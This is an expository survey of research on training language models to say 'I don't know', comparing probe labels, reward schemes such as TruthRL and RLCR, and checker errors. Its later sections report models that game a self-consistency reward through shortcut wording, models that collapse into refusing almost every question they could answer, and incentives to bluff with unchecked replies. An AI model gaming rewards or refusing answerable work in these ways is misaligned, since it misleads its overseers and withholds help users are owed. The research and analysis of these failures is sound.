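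Cheng and colleagues' main score is the percentage of questions that the model either answers correctly or abstains on when it doesn't know the answer. On TriviaQA, the score was 66.9% when they only told the model to admit ignorance, 74.8% after fine-tuning and 77.9% after preference training. A model that always abstained would score 55.0%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it would score 75.4%, more than any of the models they trained. The TriviaQA result is therefore better evidence than the Natural Questions result that the model had learned to tell known questions from unknown ones.

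In another version, they built training sets with different cut-offs and stated a confidence level in each question. A user can then make the model more or less cautious without retraining it. Kalai and colleagues similarly propose stating the scores for right and wrong answers in the question.

### Labels without reference answers

Reference answers are expensive in specialist fields, so some methods use the model's own confidence instead. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 chat models answer each TriviaQA training question once. They measured confidence by the lowest probability the model assigned to any token in its answer. They set "I don't know" as the target for the 10% of questions with the lowest confidence and kept the model's answer for the 20% with the highest. They excluded the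 rest, leaving about 23,000 questions for training.

They compared this with fine-tuning on labels from reference answers. In the table, "right answers kept" is the share of questions the original model got right that the trained model still answered correctly. "Errors removed" is the share of the original model's errors that became abstentions or right answers. The figures are for the 7-billion-parameter model. PopQA is another set of factual questions.

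| Test questions | Right answers kept: reference labels, own confidence | Errors removed: reference labels, own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80.8%, 76.1% | 78.0%, 74.0% |
| Natural Questions | 45.5%, 56.0% | 87.6%, 84.2% |
| PopQA | 62.8%, 71.1% | 83.6%, 83.0% |

Reference labels did better on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions. Elsewhere, using the model's own confidence gave a higher average of the two measures, mainly because the model kept more right answers. The exception was the 13-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, where the two methods scored almost the same (69.2 against 69.3).

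The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels' source. Chen and colleagues also trained their model to give consistent replies to three prompts: whether it knew the answer, the question itself, and whether it was sure. Without the penalty for inconsistency, the 7-billion-parameter model still did better than with reference labels on the two unfamiliar sets, but by less. Leaving out the middle 70% of questions, which are the hardest to label, may also have helped.

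If a model is confident in the wrong television station, this method would label the question known and train the model on its own error. The method also sets in advance the share of questions that get "I don't know" as the target, so a model that could correctly answer 95% of the questions would still be trained to say "I don't know" to 10% of them.

Zhang and colleagues tried a similar idea. They asked the model each question ten times and marked as "unsure" the half of the questions whose answers varied most. This beat their single-answer rule in all six ParaRel comparisons but only two of six on MMLU. The training examples still contained reference answers, so the method removed only the step of checking the model's replies.

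*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) aims for a model to state its chance of being right before it answers, instead of dividing questions into known and unknown. Ideally, the stated chance equals the model's average accuracy over many sampled answers. A developer could then choose, after training, the threshold below which the model says "I don't know". The paper also measures how much the model's answers agree with each other, which gives a signal of confidence without a reference answer.

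### Llama 3, a released model

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a form of probing that Meta used for its Llama 3 models. Developers took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. Llama 3 answered each question several times, then checked its answers against the passage and scored how informative they were. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as the training target.

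This method produces labels without people writing questions or checking answers, because each passage serves as the reference. It also finds facts that the model has seen in training but cannot recall. Requiring wrong answers to be informative excludes vague replies, which a judge might otherwise count as wrong even though they make no false claim.

The judge may make mistakes, though checking an answer against the passage should be easier than recalling the fact. The passage can also be wrong, so Meta added a limited amount of labelled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common. Meta considered the method worth using, but the report doesn't measure the effect of the probe data separately, so we can't tell from it how well the method worked.

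### Does training on unknown facts do harm?

Probing also lets researchers test the imitation argument, because they can sort facts into known and unknown before training. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked the model each question ten times, each time after a different set of example questions, and collected its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for 170 answers per fact. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was true of 36% of the facts.

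They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. At the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen. The researchers fitted this equation to the results:

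accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

Here *K* is the share of the whole dataset made up of known examples the model had learned, and *U* is the same for unknown examples. Accuracy is in percent. If half the dataset is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

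Accuracy also fell on facts the model had known well. One run trained the model only on facts it didn't know. On questions where the model's most likely answer had always been right before that training, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

This result supports the warning against training on unknown facts, but the harm differs somewhat from the habit of guessing that Schulman and Goldberg described. The model answered every question throughout the experiment, but it became worse at recalling facts it already had. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a later finding that may help explain this. After models learned new facts, they became more likely to produce the names in those facts, even in unrelated contexts.

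Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, though they cite a separate study of multiple-choice questions with similar results. They also found that training on facts the model got right with some example questions but not others gave 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for training only on the best-known facts. A strict rule, such as requiring ten correct answers out of ten, would put many of these useful examples in the "I don't know" group.

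The researchers then took the dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model trained on this dataset answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Compared with the model trained on the original answers, correct answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%.

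Abstaining on 41.3% of questions therefore reduced the share of questions the model answered correctly by 6.7 percentage points. Abstaining at random would have reduced it by about 17.8 points. The relabelled data also prevented the later drop in accuracy on answered questions, and that accuracy was still 61.8% at the end of training.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) more directly tested the habit of guessing. They proposed that a model cannot easily learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, so it learns which kind of reply usually goes with them and later gives that kind of reply to other unfamiliar questions.

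Researchers measured how unfamiliar each TriviaQA question was to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by counting the wrong answers in 12 samples. They then trained one version of the model on the correct answer to every question, a second on "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, and a third on the same number of "I don't know" replies assigned to questions at random.

As the test questions became less familiar, the first version gave more wrong answers and the second abstained more. The third abstained at about the same rate regardless of familiarity. The second and third were trained on equal amounts of abstention, so the amount alone cannot explain this difference. A model learns to track what it knows only if its training labels depend on what it knows.

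An experiment with multiple-choice questions also fits this explanation. When the training targets for unfamiliar questions were always B or C, the model became more likely to guess B or C on other unfamiliar questions. It still favoured the right letter on familiar ones.

The results don't show exactly what the model recognises. It might detect gaps in its own memory, or it might respond to features that make a question hard for most models, such as a rare name. Kang and colleagues also say that their account works best for entirely unfamiliar questions and that partly familiar ones need more study. The choice of threshold matters most for these partly familiar questions.

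### Similar questions with opposite labels

A cut-off can give very similar questions opposite labels. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, found many such pairs by comparing the model's internal activity for different questions. They argue that these pairs make it harder for the model to learn which questions it can answer, and that it therefore abstains too often.

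Suppose a model cannot tell the questions in a group apart, and 40% of them have "I don't know" as their target answer. The model learns to give that reply with probability 0.4. If it divides the remaining 0.6 equally between two other answers, each gets 0.3. If it then always gives its most likely reply, it will say "I don't know" to every question in the group, although 60% of them were labeled as known.

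Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent such conflicts with a method called CRaFT. It keeps the known questions on which the model's answers are most certain and the unknown ones on which they are least certain. It also drops unknown questions on which the model improves after a short round of training on material it already knows. The next table compares CRaFT with plain right-or-wrong labels for Llama 3 8B. Each cell gives right answers, then wrong ones. The remaining replies were abstentions.

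| Test questions | Original model | Plain labels | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8%, 33.1% | 63.9%, 21.6% | 53.3%, 9.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 80.6%, 19.5% | 79.4%, 16.2% | 74.1%, 12.7% |
| TriviaQA | 66.8%, 33.2% | 45.4%, 13.2% | 43.5%, 10.9% |
| Natural Questions | 40.3%, 59.7% | 17.2%, 25.6% | 19.0%, 27.5% |

CRaFT was meant to reduce over-abstention, but it produced fewer right answers than plain labels on three of these four tests, and on all four with Llama 2. It also produced fewer wrong answers in those seven comparisons. On MMLU, right answers fell by 10.6 percentage points and wrong answers by 12.0. That tradeoff is barely worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, but clearly worthwhile if the penalty is three times as large.

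The researchers conclude that CRaFT is better because it does better on their overall score, which works out as

right answers − (*c*/*w*) × wrong answers

where *c* and *w* are the original model's shares of right and wrong answers. A model that abstained at random, with no other change, would score zero, so the score does reward abstaining on the right questions. But the penalty for an error depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. For Llama 3 8B it corresponds to an abstention threshold of 67% on MMLU and 40% on Natural Questions, although nothing about the questions suggests that errors matter more in the first set.

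CRaFT scored 34.0 on MMLU, and training on plain labels scored 20.4. Both scored close to zero on Natural Questions, where ordinary fine-tuning also cut correct answers to 21.0%, so part of the loss probably came from damage to the model's recall rather than poor abstention.

The mix of training examples probably also made the trained model more cautious. Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every example with an answer, although the original model answered two thirds of the MMLU questions correctly. They used this ratio for both the plain labels and CRaFT, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

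### Labels that go out of date

Fine-tuning can also change what a model knows after the labels have been made. Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well. Among the MMLU questions on which it had previously given the right option a probability below one half, that probability rose for 69%.

The figure probably overstates the problem, because it counts even small rises, and "I don't know" would still be the right answer to many of these questions. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, it improved on only about 12% of the questions it initially didn't know. A developer could avoid relying on old labels by testing the model again during training, though this would require more sampling.

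*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) combined CRaFT with training to refuse unsafe requests. When the safety training came first, the final model lost a good deal of general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. The reverse order preserved general ability and factual accuracy, and the model still learned both kinds of refusal. Labels that are accurate for a model at one stage of training therefore don't guarantee that the finished model will abstain well.

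### Lucky guesses, matching errors and wording

A model that guesses at random on multiple-choice questions with four options will be right a quarter of the time, so a single-answer rule would count a quarter of those questions as known. If the model guessed afresh each time, the "at least one in ten" rule would count 94% of them as known. Requiring all ten answers to be correct would exclude nearly every lucky guess.

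The program that checks the answers can also introduce errors. Cheng and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference text, a method that agrees with human judgment about 90% of the time on TriviaQA. Strict rules magnify such errors. If the check wrongly rejected 5% of right answers, independently each time, a model that always answered correctly would still fail a rule requiring ten right answers out of ten on about 40% of questions.

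Faghih and colleagues' results suggest that a label made with one phrasing may be wrong for another. Varying the prompt when testing the model helps. Gekhman and colleagues found that with fewer than ten sets of example questions, the unknown group included more facts that the model could answer after training. With all ten sets, the trained models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

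The trained behaviour can depend on the prompt too. Chen and colleagues penalised inconsistency, which raised agreement between the replies to their three prompts from 42% to 85% on TriviaQA.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a more extreme example. Half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed the instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, because the model had learned to abstain only when instructed to.

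### Using one model's labels for another

Testing has to be repeated for each new model. When Cheng and colleagues instead trained Llama 2 on labels from two other models, its main score fell from 74.8% with its own labels to 69.0% with one set and 61.9% with the other, though those labels also contained more "I don't know" replies.

A model may need new labels if it gains access to a search engine, because the right document may let it answer a question to which it should otherwise say "I don't know." *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) bases the labels on what the model can answer with the help of the documents it retrieves.

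Reward models have a similar problem. Kang and colleagues trained one on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, with a reward of 2 for each true fact and a penalty of 3 for each false one. GPT-3.5 had learned many facts that the smaller reward model had not, so the reward model was trained on high scores for claims it could not check. It then scored unfamiliar claims much too high.

The researchers trained a second reward model on texts written by the model it was built from. In these texts, unlike the first set, most claims about unfamiliar subjects were false and scored low, so the reward model learned to score texts about them lower. An automatic fact-checker scored both sets of texts, and no person had to judge what either model knew.

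The researchers then used each reward model to train a language model. In biographies, 53% of the claims were true with the first reward model and 64% with the second, compared with 47% after training on demonstrations alone. For plot summaries, the figures were 54%, 80% and 45%. The two reward models led to about the same number of true claims, so the second's higher percentages came from fewer false claims.

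## Reinforcement learning scored against known answers

A knowledge probe's labels can go out of date. Checking the model's answers during training avoids this, because the rewards depend on what the model currently knows. Several groups have trained models this way, and their results mostly follow the theory, but some models ended up abstaining on everything and others never learned to abstain.

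### How TruthRL scores a reply

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1, so abstaining has the higher expected score when the model's chance of being right is below 50%. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared each answer with a reference answer.

They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that has the model write several replies to the same question and compares their rewards. Each reply gets an advantage:

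advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight replies to the television question, of which one is right, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". The average reward is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5, so "I don't know", which scores 0, is above average and becomes more likely. With five right answers and one wrong one, the average would be 0.5 and "I don't know" would become less likely. In general, "I don't know" becomes more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. Each group is therefore a rough test of whether the model knows the answer, and training repeats the test whenever the question comes up.

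The researchers compared this with a right-or-wrong reward that gave −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. Under that reward, a group of only wrong answers and abstentions gives the model nothing to learn from, because every reply scores the same. A group with a right answer makes abstention less likely, and abstention soon fell almost to zero. Under the three-valued reward, abstention rose in groups with no right answer and fell in groups that had at least one.

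### Right answers kept and errors avoided

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives Llama's averages over the four sets when it had to answer from memory. "Probe labels" is their version of R-Tuning, in which the target was "I don't know" only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong.

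| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told it may abstain | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning on probe labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The models trained on probe labels and on the three-valued reward abstained about equally often, but only the model trained on the reward became more accurate on the questions it answered. Greater caution alone would not have improved that accuracy, so this is good evidence that the reward taught Llama to abstain on the right questions.

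It doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats every kind of probe label. The 256-sample rule is very lenient, and a stricter one might have done better.

When the models also received web pages or encyclopedia passages, Llama averaged 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong with the three-valued reward, against 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong with the right-or-wrong reward. Abstention therefore meant about eight fewer right answers per hundred questions and 29 fewer wrong ones. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time, compared with 24% on CRAG as a whole.

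The benefit was smaller for a more capable model. On CRAG with web pages, training cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and from 26.4% to 17.3% for Llama 3.3 70B.

### What probe labels add to the reward

Wei and colleagues also combined the two approaches. On questions the probe had labelled unknown, they gave a reward of 1 for abstaining and −1 for any other response. The next table shows Llama's average score (right answers minus wrong ones) with retrieved documents.

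| Reward | Without probe labels | With probe labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 4.5 | 11.7 |
| Three-valued | 25.6 | 23.2 |

The labels improved results with the right-or-wrong reward but not with the three-valued one. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to outdated labels, since the probe ran before training. The labels were also likely redundant under the three-valued reward, because a model that gets a question wrong 256 times out of 256 already earns more by saying "I don't know" than by answering.

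Training also worked better with fresh replies from the updated model. The researchers turned probe results into fixed preference pairs and trained on them with direct preference optimisation, which gave an average score of −10.1. When they regenerated the pairs each round, the score rose to 12.6 by the third round but fell to −2.0 in the fourth.

### Varying the reward for "I don't know"

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25% and 75%. On CRAG, the abstention rate rose from 15.4% at the lowest reward to 24.0% at zero and 33.7% at the highest. They conclude that zero is best, but their score subtracts one point per error, which favours a model trained for a 50% threshold. If each error subtracted three points, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher than the one trained with zero (3.1 against −1.6).

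*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for answering "I don't know" in two smaller models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B. It used four-option medical exam questions, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. Right answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
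|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1, 50.8, 0 | 60.6, 39.3, 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4, 46.4, 7 | 60.0, 33.3, 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15, 6, 78 | 55.7, 27, 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0, 0, 100 | 48, 10.3, 41 |

The first row has a simple explanation. Blind guessing among four options already reaches the 25% threshold, so a model never gains by abstaining.

The last row depends on how much each model knew. Without the fifth option, Granite got 46.8% right and Qwen 67.5%. Answering everything would earn Granite −0.06 per question on average, well below the 0.3 for abstaining, while Qwen would earn 0.35. But Granite probably still gave up some reward by never answering. When abstaining earned 0, it got 15 of its 21 answers right, or 71%, so it apparently could find some questions above the 65% threshold. (The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.)

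In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) gave 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. With these scores, answering earns more on average than refusing only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. They added smaller rewards for correct formatting and for true statements in the model's reasoning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested it on 300 SimpleQA questions.

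| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| Refusal earns 1 | 5 | 173 | 122 |
| Refusal earns −1 | 3 | 236 | 61 |

Rewarding refusals removed 61 errors, but the counts give little support to the researchers' claim that the model learned the limits of its knowledge. If the original model had refused another 61 questions at random, it would have kept about four of its five right answers. The trained model was still wrong on 97% of the questions it answered, even though the reward favoured answering only if it was at least two thirds sure. When the researchers later sampled five replies per question, using two models and two question sets, accuracy on the questions answered fell in three of the four comparisons.

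When refusals and errors both received a reward of −1, refusals rose early in training and then fell as the model learned to guess. The researchers attribute the early rise to the penalty for errors, but that penalty alone gave no reason to refuse, since refusals received the same one. The other rewards may have had some effect. The theory predicts the later guessing.

### How a model can fall silent

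Granite's complete silence is an example of a wider problem, which Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse mathematically. Suppose a model answers a question with probability *a*. Training doesn't adjust *a* directly but changes its log-odds, log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), and the effect of a small change on *a* is proportional to

a(1 − a)

This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Once a model has almost stopped answering, training therefore does almost nothing to make it start again, even on questions where answering would earn a higher reward. Developers usually rely on a penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent such extremes, but the penalty's effect shrinks by the same factor.

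The model doesn't learn about each question separately, so training it to abstain on hard questions also makes it more likely to abstain on easy ones. If the training questions are so hard that answering all of them would lose points on average, the model may stop answering before it has learned to tell the easy questions from the hard ones.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen 2.5 1.5B by training it on a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 easy questions that were not in the training data, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

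A 7-billion-parameter model also began refusing almost every question within ten steps, kept doing so for about 6,000 more, and then started answering again. In both models, the researchers tied the choice between answering and refusing to the first word of the reply, so a model free to phrase its own refusals might behave differently.

Average reward rises from a negative number towards zero during such a collapse, so a developer who watched only the reward curve would think training was going well.

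GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cause a separate problem once answers are rare. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and one answers. The division rescales that answer's advantage to about 2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for errors. Training then favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure, even if the developer meant to require 75% or 99%. *Honesty over Accuracy* proposes setting the penalty to 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, but here both penalties would have the same effect. Leaving out the division avoids the problem.

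The scores in TruthRL already correspond to a 50% threshold, so this distortion doesn't affect them. Che and colleagues suggest that retrieved documents may also have kept Wei and colleagues' models from collapsing by making more questions answerable.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same three-valued reward without retrieval and got much more abstention. After training, Llama 3.1 8B abstained 53.6% of the time on Natural Questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B 83.0%. Qwen's right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. The researchers found that early in training, the groups with abstentions mostly contained no right answers, so nearly all of them pushed the model towards abstaining.

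The remedy has two stages. In the first, many questions carry a right-or-wrong reward, so the model improves its recall before it learns to be cautious. In the second, abstaining earns 1 if no reply in the group is right and −1 if any is. Llama then got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the three-valued reward.

Part of that difference comes from a lower threshold for answering. In a group of eight where the other seven replies are all answers, abstaining is rewarded only if all seven are wrong. A model therefore does better to answer whenever its chance of being right is above about 20%, and larger groups lower that threshold further. The method scores slightly higher if an error loses one point (26.0 against 23.4) and lower if an error loses three (−7.4 against 0.4).

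Other papers also adjust the reward for each question. *TIAR* (2026) criticises the fixed 50% threshold and proposes a reward of 1 − 2*p* for abstaining, where *p* is the group's success rate. The average reward for answering is 2*p* − 1, which is higher only if *p* exceeds one half, so the threshold is still 50%. The change only strengthens the incentive to answer above that threshold and to abstain below it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies models that search the web, for which refusing takes much less work than a search of several steps. It gives a smaller reward for refusing questions the model often gets right.

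### A model that never says "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already does at least occasionally. In Jha and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, the untrained Granite model abstained on 0.03% of problems, even though the prompt allowed it. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight replies to the same problem would contain an abstention. After training, the model never abstained.

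*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing the penalty for errors doesn't help. Its rewards are 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where *t* is the threshold. If every reply in a group is an answer, raising *t* lowers each reward and the group average by the same amount, so the advantages stay the same and the model learns nothing about the penalty for errors.

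Wei and colleagues' models did not have this difficulty, because the prompt told them to say "I don't know" when unsure and they sometimes did so before training. For models that don't say it before training, Schulman and Goldberg proposed teaching the phrase through demonstrations first. Jha and colleagues tried this with two sets of labels. They made "I don't know" the target answer for a random 30% of questions in one set, and for the questions the model had got wrong in the other.

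| Granite on mathematics | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Random labels first | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| Labels from the model's errors first | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

Both kinds of demonstration got the model to abstain, and the random labels did better. Kang and colleagues found that random labels don't teach a model which questions are unfamiliar, but here the demonstrations only have to introduce a phrase for abstaining, and the rewards can then teach the model when to use it. The comparison isn't a fair test of label quality, because the labels based on errors also made about 60% of replies abstentions before reinforcement learning began, compared with about 30% for the random ones. With either kind of demonstration, the model gave fewer right answers than the model trained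 without them, which got 66% right.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A fixed reward for "I don't know" trains the model to use a single confidence threshold for answering. Terven and colleagues tried to make the threshold adjustable by stating it in the prompt and training Qwen 3 14B on several values. Raising the requested threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered by only two percentage points. That share changed by about as much in a control model whose reward did not depend on the requested threshold.

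An alternative is to have the model answer every question and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy.

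Suppose the answer is right with probability *p*. With probability *p* the reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)², and otherwise it is −*q*². The average is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. For any given answer, the model therefore scores highest by stating its confidence honestly, which earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If it gives one television station a 40% chance and another 30%, naming the first with honest confidence earns 0.16 on average, and naming the second earns 0.09.

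The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, naming the first station with honest confidence would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues show that replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another common measure, causes the same problem even with the correctness term. The model would then need about a 65% chance of being right for a sincere answer to score higher on average than a deliberate error.

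RLCR's reward is also closely related to TruthRL's. A model that states 100% confidence earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong. If it states 0%, it earns 0 either way, the same as for "I don't know" in TruthRL. If the model could state only those two values, its reward would be exactly TruthRL's three-valued reward. RLCR also allows every confidence level in between, so the developer or user can choose the confidence threshold for answering after training.

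It also avoids the exploration problem, since the model attempts every question and never has to discover that it can abstain. However, the model still writes answers that may have only a 5% chance of being right, and something outside the model has to hide them from the user.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions come with paragraphs to read, and separately on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with training on a right-or-wrong reward and then asking the model to state its confidence. Lower calibration error is better.

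| Trained and tested on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Accuracy hardly changed and both measures of confidence improved, so the model did more than lower its confidence on every answer. But discrimination, which abstention depends on, improved less than calibration. On HotpotQA, the probabilities that the right-or-wrong model assigned to its own answers separated right from wrong slightly better (0.72) than RLCR's stated confidence did. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to predict errors scored 0.78.

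The HotpotQA result is also limited evidence that a model can recognize gaps in its memory. The researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. A model could learn to lower its confidence when a paragraph was missing, which is useful but different from noticing that it never learned a fact.

Che and colleagues also recommend training confidence instead of abstention, but with more weight on correctness. Under RLCR, raising the chance of being right from 1% to 2% increases the average reward by only 0.0003, which gives the model little incentive to improve on its hardest questions. Doubling the correctness term raises the gain to 0.0103. When they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the doubled term on the same mixture of questions that had made it stop answering, its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers estimated the model's confidence from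 its internal activity instead of having it state its confidence in words.

Researchers can also use known answers to train a separate model that decides which answers to show. Terven and colleagues did this with a copy of Qwen 3 14B that learned to predict whether an answer was right. On TriviaQA, the combined system answered 30.9% of questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. The best of their models trained to abstain answered 27.6% and got 22.1% of those wrong. The two methods used different amounts of training, and on Natural Questions neither did better than abstaining on everything.

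### Rewarding agreement instead of truth

Kale and Dhami (2025) try to do without known answers in *KnowRL*, which shares its name with Ren and colleagues' paper. They have a model invent tasks that it classes as feasible or infeasible for itself, then judge each task eight times. The reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority, so six matching judgments out of eight give a reward of 0.75.

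After 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B was consistent about its own tasks 43.0% of the time, up from 33.6%. (The abstract's 28% gain is relative.) Its score on an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions rose from 56.1 to 63.1. But a model can easily be consistent without self-knowledge. If it always judges that it can name the television station, it gets full reward even if it always names the wrong one. The models also found shortcuts, such as writing tasks with wording that made agreement likely, and the researchers had to filter these out.

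### Where the checker fails

Every method that uses known answers depends on a checker that can recognise them. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the question is how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The model answered "0", while the reference answer is a sentence saying that Lizzo has never won it. Their AI grader accepted the model's answer, but a program that compares the text would have rejected it.

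When trained with a simple rule-based checker instead, the model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. This fits the earlier analysis of rater error, in which a model at a 50% threshold should stop answering once the checker rejects half of its right answers.

Terven and colleagues also used text matching, and afterwards reviewed 150 replies. ChatGPT proposed labels for the review, and one person then checked them. Of the 62 replies that the program had marked wrong, 40 were right. They didn't choose the sample to be representative, so this isn't an overall error rate, but many of the penalties in training may have been undeserved.

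AI graders make fewer mistakes of this kind, but like human raters they can make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong answers. If a grader accepted a fifth of wrong answers, a 50% confidence threshold for answering would fall to 37.5%. Che and colleagues warn that a grader that gives credit for hedged text would weaken the incentive to report confidence honestly, and they limit their claims to grading by program. Wei and colleagues had two other AI models regrade the CRAG replies, and the results barely changed, so their model is unlikely to have learned to exploit one grader, though all three graders could share a flaw.

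Long replies are harder to score because they can contain both true and false claims. Ren and colleagues tried rewarding a model for the share of claims in its reasoning that could be confirmed. GPT-4o-mini split the reasoning into separate claims and checked each against a knowledge base. Reasoning with nine true claims and one false one earns 0.9, even if the false claim is the one that matters. When the researchers used this reward without scoring the final answer, the model did not learn to withhold doubtful answers. Wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 74.0% to 80.7%, and refusals fell from 24.0% to 17.3%.

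For some questions, a checker can confirm one answer but not the opposite one. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether a short computer program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm, or answer "correct", which no number of tests can prove. The researchers gave a fixed reward *b* for "correct" without checking it, and a reward *r* for a valid failing input.

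On a buggy program, a model that finds a valid input with probability *p* gets an average reward of *pr* for trying and *b* for bluffing, so trying is better when *p* exceeds *b*/*r*. An unchecked "I don't know" creates the same choice, and the researchers cite one of their own experiments on abstention in school mathematics as an example. Across seven test conditions, no model collapsed into the unchecked reply when *pr* exceeded *b*.

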